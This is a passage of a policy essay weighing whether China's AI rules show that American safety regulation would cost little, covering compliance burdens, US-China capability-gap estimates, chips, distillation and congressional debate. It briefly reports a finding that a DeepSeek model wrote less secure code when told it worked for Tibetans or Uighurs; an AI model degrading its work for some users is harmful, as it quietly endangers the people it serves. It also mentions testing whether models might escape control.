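China's experience is therefore relevant to an American law that would require companies to screen training data or test a chatbot's refusals before launch, but much less relevant to a law on dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, a company needs biologists to try to get that help from it with its refusals switched off. To find out whether the model might escape control, the company has to let it act and watch what it does. China's filing standard requires neither test, so the months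 a Chinese developer spends waiting are little help in estimating how much such tests would burden an American developer.

This objection weakens the equal-burden version most, because its advocates can't claim that Chinese competitors already do such tests. The compatibility version requires only that Chinese companies bear a burden, so the objection weakens it less, but more so the further an American proposal is from screening and refusal tests.

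## Have the rules slowed Chinese AI?

The filtering and refusal training that Chinese rules require might take developers little time and do no harm to a model's other abilities. The version of the strictness argument that says the rules slow China down holds only if the burden is large.

The rules could slow developers in five ways. Filtering training data could remove useful material, and training a model to give approved answers could make it worse at other tasks. Waiting for approval could delay products, the rules could discourage companies from entering the market, and compliance could take staff away from research.

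### Filtered data and approved answers

The national standard's 5% limit can make a company reject a whole forum because of a small share of bad posts, even if the rest includes years of useful programming discussion. Outsiders can't easily measure such losses because they don't know what developers threw away.

Test scores give indirect evidence of filtering's effects. If filtering had removed much of Chinese models' general knowledge, they should do badly on knowledge tests. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It did much worse than Opus on abstract puzzles (46% against 63%) and on rewriting programs in another programming language (44% against 60%). Political filtering probably didn't cause the low puzzle score. However, the science questions don't cover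 history or politics, where filtering would do the most damage, and DeepSeek may not have filtered its data as thoroughly as the standard requires.

According to Delaney's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*, experts told American lawmakers in September 2023 that censorship put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. A good experiment would take two copies of the same model, train one to give approved answers, and compare both on programming and mathematics to measure the effect of the political training.

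*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike saw a DeepSeek model write less secure code when they told it that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Training a model to avoid political subjects may therefore affect its unrelated work, although the model could also have picked up hostile associations from its training text. Because the researchers compared one model's work for different customers, we can't tell from their finding how well it would have written code for everyone else without the political training.

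Two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model allow another rough comparison. The May 2025 version, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored 141.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 139.3 of the original January version. DeepSeek had made other improvements in those four months, so the extra censorship could still have reduced the model's general ability, but by less than the other work raised it.

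### Waiting, staying out and paperwork

A company waiting for approval has already trained its model, and its engineers can start on the next one, so a four-month wait doesn't set research back by four months. The company does lose revenue and users, and a start-up without revenue may struggle to pay for its next training run.

The rules seem to have little effect on later versions. Z.ai released seven versions of its GLM model between August 2025 and August 2026, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3, or about one every two months. It could hardly have kept up that pace if each version had waited several months for approval. Z.ai did delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the risk that people would use the model for cyberattacks.

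Sheehan reports that the requirements led some companies to move from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology, though he doesn't say how many. China still has plenty of developers. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence who counts more than 1,100 language models in the Chinese market. He describes a price war and thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030. One of the companies that left might have become another DeepSeek, but a shortage of competitors isn't holding the industry back.

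The companies that switched to industrial AI were also doing what the government wanted. Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a House committee, lists manufacturing and health care among the fields where Beijing is promoting AI.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that China's standards may mean "months of paperwork and delays" for smaller developers, but gives no figures. The national standard allows a rough estimate of the staff time. If a company needs two minutes to check each of 4,000 training documents and 1,000 answers, and ten minutes to write each of 3,000 test questions, the work would take about 670 hours, or four months for one person. At a start-up with 20 employees, that is less than 2% of a year's working time.

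The minute counts are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the time engineers must spend retraining a model that fails. That time may well be a bigger loss than the paperwork, because those engineers would otherwise be improving the model.

### Sheehan's case that China advanced anyway

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He was replying to President Trump, who had called off a signing of the June 2026 order on testing frontier models, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Trump signed the order two weeks later, and Sheehan published his account the next day.

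He accepts that the testing requirements in the Interim Measures slowed the release of Chinese models at first. Some companies waited several months for approval. When the measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were already far behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. Instead, leading Chinese companies began producing models that competed with American ones on capability and beat them on efficiency. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology companies.

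Sheehan's main explanation is that policy matters much less than money, researchers and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and large companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and resources to build at scale.

Sheehan also credits the way China regulates. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, improved on them in later ones, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but they learned from years of meetings with companies. He thinks this has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

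He claims only that China's experience shows competition and regulation "are not incompatible". He writes that regulation "didn't cause" China to catch up and that Washington shouldn't simply imitate Beijing. He also notes that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have far more money and computing power.

Sheehan's conclusion is reasonable, but his explanations limit what American lawmakers can learn from it. If talent and money matter far more than policy, they could have kept Chinese companies advancing even if the rules caused months of delay. And if officials became more reasonable as they learned, companies made some of their progress under a lighter burden than the written rules suggest. An opponent of regulation could accept Sheehan's account and still argue that China would have advanced faster without the rules.

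### The gap since 2023

Estimates of how far China has caught up differ. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* contrasted Stanford University's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead, with David Sacks's estimate that the United States was six to nine months ahead.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking.

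The table lists these results alongside other estimates. The lag for R1 is calculated from Epoch AI's scores, and the lags for GLM-5.2 are calculated from release dates.

| Date | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Chinese researchers' impressions | 2 to 3 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, which outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on the same index | At most 4 months |
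| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country against the best closed ones, on Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash against an Anthropic model on the LiveBench test | 3% of the score |
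| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as Tom's Hardware reported from Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The gap hasn't shrunk steadily in these figures. Chinese developers came close in January 2025, then fell back to about half a year behind or slightly more. The open-weight gap also grew, from three months in Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Staying about seven months behind requires moving as fast as the leader. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Chinese companies have roughly kept that pace while following the CAC's rules.

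### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's, which included two that weren't public. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

Developers can prepare for public tests. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, it is standard practice across the industry for companies to buy training data for the tests on which they trail. This can inflate American scores too, but a company that is behind has more tests to catch up on, so public scores may overstate the abilities of Chinese models more.

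The gap can also look different when measured in percentages rather than months. Mint reports that the gap on LiveBench fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October. But a percentage gap can shrink simply because the test has become too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, four models, including DeepSeek's and OpenAI's best, all scored between 93% and 96% on one mathematics competition, although they differed widely on harder tasks.

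CAISI tries to avoid this problem with a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score, θ, and each question a difficulty score, δ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. An easy question that every model answers correctly therefore does little to distinguish them.

On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI plots the scores against release dates and estimates how long ago American models reached the Chinese level.

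That last step is hard because companies release models at irregular intervals. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the nearest American model below the Chinese one, count from the nearest one above it, or draw trend lines through both countries' results.

The estimated lag of Chinese models depends on which American model they are compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. That put it ahead of GPT-5, which scored 150 and was eight and a half months old, but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight and a half months behind.

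The date of the comparison also matters. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index when it appeared in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Finally, the gap between Chinese and American models differs by skill, and it is wider for cyberattacks than for ordinary chatbot use. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws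 on average.

People can agree on the size of the gap but disagree about what it means. CAISI presented eight months as a lag, while Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) took the same figure as a sign that the American lead "may be slim".

### Chips, money, talent and copying

Several other things were speeding Chinese developers up or slowing them down while the rules were in force.

A shortage of advanced chips probably slowed Chinese AI the most. The United States restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Feith (2026), a former American official who wants stricter controls, told a Senate committee that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chan is less enthusiastic about export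 controls but agrees that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to chips the main constraint on their ambitions. That suggests the CAC's rules matter less, though less strongly than it seems to, because a Chinese executive can safely blame Washington for a delay but would take a risk by blaming the regulator that approves the company's products.

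Some of the chip shortage was Beijing's own choice. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China had not bought the American chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy, apparently because its leaders preferred to support domestic chipmakers. This delay came from industrial policy, so it isn't evidence of how much safety tests or filing slow Chinese AI companies, though an advocate can still say that the government slowed them.

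Smuggling eased the chip shortage. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rented advanced chips in data centres abroad.

American companies also have much more money. Chan says Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone.

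The Chinese government offsets part of the burden of its rules with subsidies. Many cities hand out vouchers that typically pay 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computers to train AI, according to American Affairs. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has offered vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each. A company might gain more from cheaper computing than it loses by spending months on the filing process, but an American law on testing models wouldn't necessarily come with a subsidy.

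China requires its chatbots to avoid politics, but it also protects them from foreign competitors such as ChatGPT. American AI companies block users in China, but Lohn notes that China's internet censorship system blocks their services too.

Chan says that Chinese researchers made up as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. They had a strong incentive to find ways to do more with fewer chips. Many Chinese models use only part of their network for each word they process, and others store their parameters with less precision to save memory.

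Chinese researchers also built on work that American companies had published. DeepSeek's memory-saving method, for example, modifies the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in 2017 and that nearly all chatbots use. Chan notes that American companies now share less of their research, so this help may be shrinking.

The most disputed form of help is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and The Korea Times reported that three American agencies, including the FBI, made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and can't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American experts recognize.

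If distillation matters a great deal, China's experience is less relevant to the United States. A company that can learn from a stronger competitor's model may be able to make up a regulatory delay quickly, but the leading company has no stronger model to learn from.

### What would show the cost of the rules

Measuring how much the rules have slowed Chinese AI would require comparing China with a China that had never adopted them. The gap with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because it also reflects differences in chips, money and talent, as well as copying. If Chinese models were seven months behind in 2026, they might have been five months behind without the rules, or still seven.

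Comparing China before and after the rules doesn't work well either. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so there were few earlier Chinese chatbots to measure. The United States tightened its chip restrictions two months later, and a slowdown that autumn could have come from either change.

If Chinese companies would still have trailed American ones without the rules, the rules can't have set them back by more than the current gap, which is about eight months on CAISI's measure. The chip shortage almost certainly accounts for part of that gap, so the rules' share is probably well below eight months. The delay could still be large enough to matter in a close race.

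A better method would compare companies that have to file with companies that are exempt because they sell only abroad or use their models internally. It would measure how fast each group's models improved before and after August 2023. If the exempt companies' models gained 20 points on Epoch AI's index over two years and the public-facing companies' models gained 18, the two-point difference would equal about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

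Comparing companies covered by the rules with exempt ones would also have problems. Companies can choose which group they belong to, and the exempt group would include some that left the chatbot market because of the rules. The best-known Chinese developers run public chatbots, so few exempt companies have similar ability. Companies also don't usually publish test results for models they keep in-house.

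Measurement error is another obstacle. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159 points, a spread equal to roughly nine months of progress. A researcher could not detect a seven-week delay from one model and would need results from many.

Narrower questions would be easier to answer. Researchers could compare when a company released a model abroad with when it opened the same model to the public in China, which would show how long approval delayed the launch. If some local regulators process applications faster than others for reasons unrelated to the applicants, researchers could also check whether companies that waited longer went on to produce weaker models.

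Until someone makes such comparisons, the evidence supports a limited version of premise 3. The rules delayed some launches and drove some companies out of generative AI, but they didn't prevent rapid progress, and the available evidence doesn't separate the harm they did from the effects of other events. This is enough to support the compatibility version, as long as its advocates don't claim that the rules did no harm, but the slowed-rival version also needs evidence that the rules are still holding Chinese developers back.

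## Does it follow that American restraint costs little?

Even if China's rules on public chatbots are stricter than American ones, officials enforce them, and complying with them takes developers time, an American legislator would still need to know how much a new American rule would reduce the American lead. Versions of the strictness argument differ on this.

### From "China is held back" to "China caught up anyway"

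In 2023, advocates of American AI rules pointed to China's handicaps. The newsletter article *Regulate or Compete?*, from Navigating AI Risks, cited Beijing's rule on recommendation algorithms, its draft rules on generative AI, and the 2021 crackdown on technology companies, which erased $1 trillion of their market value. It concluded that the American lead was large enough for the United States to adopt guardrails even if they stifled innovation.

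By 2025, advocates of AI regulation were pointing to China's success. In Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025), *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that China's heavier national regulation had "in no way stopped them from catching up". Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who worked in China for about two decades, made the same argument in 2026 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He thinks it is fine for the United States to regulate because regulation in China "really hasn't slowed them down that much".

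Today's American lead equals the lead the United States would have if neither country regulated, plus the delay that Chinese rules cause, minus the delay that American rules cause. If the lead is seven months and Chinese rules account for three of them, American rules that caused the same delay would reduce it to four. If Chinese rules account for none of the lead, similar American rules would presumably cause no delay either, and the lead would stay at seven months.

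The first case is a problem for the slowed-rival version, because evidence that Chinese rules hurt Chinese developers is also evidence that similar rules would hurt American ones. The United States could still decide to use three months of its lead on safety, but its lead would then be three months shorter. In the second case, restraint would do little harm to American developers, but Americans couldn't rely on China being slowed by its own rules.

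The equal-burden version fails if Chinese rules caused a one-off delay, because today's American lead already includes whatever time Chinese developers lost, and an equal American delay would shrink it. The argument works better if Chinese rules add a little more delay every year, because equal American rules would then only stop the lead from growing. But the gap hasn't grown steadily since 2023, so there is little sign that the delay is accumulating.

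For China's rules to offset American ones, both must also burden the same activity. China's filing requirement delays the public launch of a chatbot. An American law that delayed launches would cause a delay at the same stage, even if developers tested for different things. But Chinese developers don't need official approval for training runs, so a four-month wait to launch in Shanghai can't offset four months in which an American licensing rule keeps engineers from training their next model.

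### Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates what safety laws would cost American developers, leaving Chinese rules out of the calculation. Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk of hostile superintelligent AI seriously, considers SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill that the policy writer Dean Ball proposed. Their most expensive requirement is testing whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

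He reaches his figure in five steps:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. He estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year.
2. A large company would pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million.
3. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth.
4. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs.
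5. He adds perhaps another 1% for what safety advocates may ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location.

Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. If, before the laws, American developers could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

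His estimate depends most on the figure for training costs. He puts testing at 1% of a $25 billion training run, or $250 million. Testing a cheap model costs about as much as testing an expensive one, so if a training run cost only $1 billion, testing would add 25% and shorten the American lead by five to ten weeks. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so the true training cost could be far from his figure. His estimate of the American lead, one to two years, is also longer than the gap between the two countries' models, which has averaged seven months.

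The estimate works for duties that a company can meet by spending money, such as hiring testers or writing reports, but not for a law that makes the company wait, because spending more can't shorten a compulsory 90-day delay.

### Tests and pauses against a lead of months

The next table illustrates how a single delay to every leading American model would change a lead of four or eight months, counting 30 days as one month. It is not a forecast. The 30-day and 90-day delays come from the final and draft versions of Trump's June order, respectively, but the table treats them as compulsory. The last two columns assume that Chinese developers lose half as much time as American ones.

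| American delay | 4-month lead, China unaffected | 8-month lead, China unaffected | 4-month lead, China loses half as much | 8-month lead, China loses half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test | 3 months | 7 months | 3.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 90-day test | 1 month | 5 months | 2.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Six-month pause | China 2 months ahead | 2 months | 1 month | 5 months |

A 30-day test would leave most of a four-month or eight-month American lead intact, whereas a six-month pause could reverse a four-month lead. A 90-day test is harder to judge because it is tolerable with an eight-month lead but would nearly use up a four-month one. Estimates of the current gap cover that whole range.

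Whether a company can keep developing new models during a legally required test matters as much as the test's length. If engineers can start on the next model while evaluators examine the finished one, customers get each model later, but research doesn't fall behind and the delay doesn't grow. If the company can't start a successor until the test ends, and it normally produces a new model every six months, a 90-day test would add three months to every cycle. China would erase a four-month lead by the end of the second cycle, after 18 months, and an eight-month lead by the end of the third, after 27. Even a 30-day test would use up a four-month lead in a little over two years.

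Chinese developers probably wouldn't carry on at full speed if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example in which learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese companies. If American companies then held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have only older ones to learn from, and would lose about six months too. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer testing before release to leave the real gap roughly as it is. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), by an international relations scholar, also argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI.

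ChinaTalk is less optimistic about limits on computing power or research methods, which it expects to erase a good part of the American lead but not all. Alexander's conversion implies that halving American computing power would shorten that lead by about four to seven months, most of what current tests show.

Chinese companies' dependence on American models is a better reason than the strictness of Chinese rules to think the United States would lose little through restraint. That reason would be just as strong if the CAC abolished its filing requirement.

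### Burdens that add up

Someone who accepts that one safety law adds 1% to training costs may still worry about the combined effect of many. Ten rules that each added 1% would reduce a tenfold advantage to about ninefold, a loss of two weeks to a month on Alexander's conversion. Ten rules that each added 10% would reduce it to less than fourfold, a loss of five to ten months, which is as much as the whole measured lead.

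Alexander answers this objection by arguing that chips matter far more. He cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projects that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with legal sales of advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with the companies that would get the chips, but Chinese executives have also called chips their main constraint.

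That reply sets priorities but doesn't remove the worry, because any loss from regulation adds to any loss from chip sales. Alexander also accuses many opponents of safety laws of ignoring chips, but not all of them do. For example, Samuel Field of the Pinsker Centre, a British think tank, argues in DC Journal that over-regulation helps China and that Washington must keep restricting chips.

America's chip advantage may not last, either. Graylin describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips and, by his account, came within months of the best American models. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035, and accepts that strict American rules would then be a much bigger risk.

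Small companies feel the burden of accumulated regulation first. Abiri, who rejects the race objection, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain loans. Safety laws that cover only the largest AI developers avoid that problem, but laws that cover everyone who uses AI may not.

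### Deployment, self-improvement and the military

Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in the use of AI rather than in the quality of its models. He says Chinese planners expect to trail by a year or two and to make up for it by putting good-enough AI into robots, factories and drones. Graylin agrees that the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through industry, and that only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's focus on human-level AI.

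If they are right, a law on testing frontier models puts little at risk, but a law on businesses that use AI could matter a great deal. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced. He thinks it would have made some schools, hospitals and employers give up on AI, a loss that no advantage in chips would make up for.

The strictness argument doesn't help much here. China's filing rules are heaviest for public chatbots, and the Interim Measures don't apply to factories that use AI internally. Chinese regulation is therefore lightest on industrial uses of AI, where China most hopes to get ahead.

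The opposite worry is that a small lead in models could decide everything. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up sharply. If it became five times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old speed, and a 90-day delay would lose 15 months of it. Trump's claim that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" makes most sense on this view.

Graylin doubts that AI will improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months decides the contest. He argues that even a very intelligent system needs experiments and access to the world to learn anything new, and those take time. He also points out that China refused American chips that he thinks were about twice as good as Huawei's, which a government that believed a few months would be decisive probably wouldn't have done. But the refusal is only evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and they could be wrong.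 Fast self-improvement would also make tests more valuable, because developers would have less time to notice a dangerous system before it became much more capable. Both opponents and supporters of testing can therefore cite fast self-improvement, and whether China regulates AI more strictly doesn't determine which side is right.

A simpler objection is that China's public-facing rules don't cover state and military projects, and Party leaders could waive the rules for others. Field mentions researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who won a government contract after studying AI for automated "kill webs" in naval combat. Americans can't learn from filings how fast such work is moving. An American law could exempt military systems too, but the armed forces buy models from the same few companies that a frontier law would regulate, so the law could still slow the Pentagon's suppliers.

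### Did Jensen Huang say that China's rules are looser?

In November 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seemed to contradict the argument that China regulates AI more strictly. He told the Financial Times at a conference in London that "China is going to win the AI race." The newspaper's report, as reproduced in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025), opened by attributing the predicted win to lower energy costs and "looser regulations".

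"Looser regulations" was the newspaper's paraphrase. In the remarks it quoted, Huang complained of Western "cynicism", warned that American states could produce "50 new regulations", and contrasted this with Chinese energy subsidies for companies that run domestic chips, saying "Power is free." He didn't compare the CAC's rules with American ones in any of those remarks. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) also lists export restrictions among his reasons.

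Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang softened the prediction the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". A week earlier he had said the United States was well ahead. Nvidia could not sell its most advanced chips to China at the time, and Huang valued that market at $50 billion, so he had a reason to make American policy look self-defeating. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China ‘Will Win’ the Global AI Race* objected that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that Trump's AI plan was deregulatory.

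As his remarks suggest, cheap electricity, like the cities' computing vouchers, offsets part of the burden of Chinese rules. A comparison of rules alone would miss this.

### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Abiri challenges the race objection by examining the case for deregulation rather than how strict China is. He rejects three assumptions that would have to hold for deregulation to be worthwhile: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than lightly governed AI removes.

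Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He explains that AI advances spread quickly. Running a model of a given quality became 280 times cheaper in two years, developers published most new models openly, and researchers took what they knew to new employers.

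His figures end in February 2025, around when Chinese models came closest to American ones. The American lead has since widened again, though it could still be lost. Each American model soon loses its advantage, but American companies as a group have stayed ahead for years by releasing better ones.

Abiri accepts that the approval process held back Baidu's Ernie Bot, but says that most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. This is more optimistic than the Hangzhou employee's account. He also cites Britain's financial regulator, whose supervised trial scheme for new products cut the average time to authorization by 40%. His other example is the US Food and Drug Administration, where the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 as Congress reformed the process, even though approvals rose.

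These cases show that regulators can become much faster without abandoning their standards, but they are less reassuring about a race. A drug company can accept a 9.9-month review because its competitors face the same wait, but if only American AI models faced a review that long, it would last longer than even an eight-month lead. Abiri concludes that the design of the rules matters more than whether there are any, which is easier to defend than the claim that rules have no drawbacks.

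Abiri argues that restraint brings a net gain in security, because a country that races without safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage. In the near term it gets more disinformation and cyberattacks, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The advantage is temporary because AI spreads so fast that rivals soon have the same dangerous abilities.

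This is his strongest argument, since even a country with a secure lead could be harmed by its own models. But the speed at which AI spreads also weakens his case. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable open-weight model six months after an American one, with weaker protection against misuse, American safeguards provide about six months of protection. That can be valuable if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems. It is less useful against biological weapons, because defences against them take much longer to build.

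Alexander goes further and suggests that safety laws could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which also protects the models from Chinese spies. Chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. He adds that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. He doesn't estimate the size of these possible gains.

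### Which American rules the argument could support

The strictness argument is strongest for American requirements that resemble Chinese ones, such as labelling AI-generated content, protecting users of companion chatbots, screening training data, and testing a chatbot's refusals before its public launch. It would also apply to a 30-day test of a finished model if engineers could keep working on the next model in the meantime, because the test would be shorter than the wait Chinese companies have described.

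China's filing rules don't require tests of dangerous capabilities, so the case that such tests are affordable has to rest on estimates like Alexander's and the details of the law. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 hardly need the argument, since they don't delay releases.

The argument can't support training licences, limits on how companies use their models in-house, caps on computing power or a pause by the United States alone. Chinese laboratories face no equivalent restrictions, and the delays could be as long as the American lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar distinction. He wants developers to pace their work so that safeguards can keep up, but Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he doesn't want to halt training and thinks slowing too much could let China close the gap.

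Alexander notes that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too, and that Pause AI, the campaign group he regards as the most extreme, asks for a treaty. But a treaty that banned new models could favour China. American companies are mainly building AI models while China is still working on its chips, so China could keep improving its chips during the ban and would be in a stronger position when the ban ended. Alexander thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chipmaking, compensate the United States in some other way, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up on chips.

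## How the argument fared in Congress

Since 2023, members of Congress have repeatedly brought up China in AI debates, but they have seldom mentioned that China regulates AI. Europe was usually the example of regulation, and China the example of speed. Few people argued at a hearing or on the floor that China's rules are stricter than those of the United States, and there is no sign that the argument decided a vote.

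### China in the hearings of 2023

In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, opposed the idea at a hearing. He asked whether Americans should expect competitors elsewhere to consider "taking a break", according to Kasperowicz in *AI pause cedes power to China, harms development of 'democratic' AI*. Experts at the hearing warned that a pause would give China an advantage in both AI breakthroughs and ethical guidelines. No Chinese rule stops companies from training models, so pointing to the strictness of China's rules could not have answered Rounds's objection.

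Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used the worry about guidelines as a reason to regulate. In a June 2023 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he warned that if the United States didn't set the norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set them instead. His concern was whose rules the world would follow, so his argument didn't depend on whether Chinese rules burdened Chinese companies.

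The Senate Intelligence Committee came closer to the strictness argument on 19 September 2023. Its Democratic chairman, Mark Warner, said he hoped to hear how "both allies and rivals" were responding to AI with their own regulatory proposals. Benjamin Jensen, of CSIS and the Marine Corps University, told the committee that authoritarian governments are rigid and brittle, citing their rules on keeping training data faithful to socialist thought. He said such governments fear open debate and "that fear is our opportunity", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

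Jeffrey Ding, one of Toner's co-authors on the *Foreign Affairs* article, named three bottlenecks for Chinese language models: censorship, limited computing power, and reliance on Western companies to open new lines of research. American models did better than Chinese ones even on questions asked in Chinese. Ding thought China's deeper weakness was in spreading new technology through its economy. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. He urged the senators to "keep calm" and reminded them of a 1969 CIA assessment, which found that the Soviet Union was falling further behind in technology when many Americans feared it was catching up.

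Jensen and Ding had made the first half of the slowed-rival version of the argument, but neither concluded in his opening statement that the United States had room to regulate. Jensen wanted better-trained analysts and government data that agencies could share, while Ding wanted Americans to stop exaggerating what China could do.

Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, worried instead that Americans might want limits on AI for moral reasons and then face "an adversary who did not place those limits". He imagined a war against an enemy with an AI general that made decisions faster and more accurately than people could. Chinese rules on chatbots don't address this concern, because they don't apply to the Chinese military.

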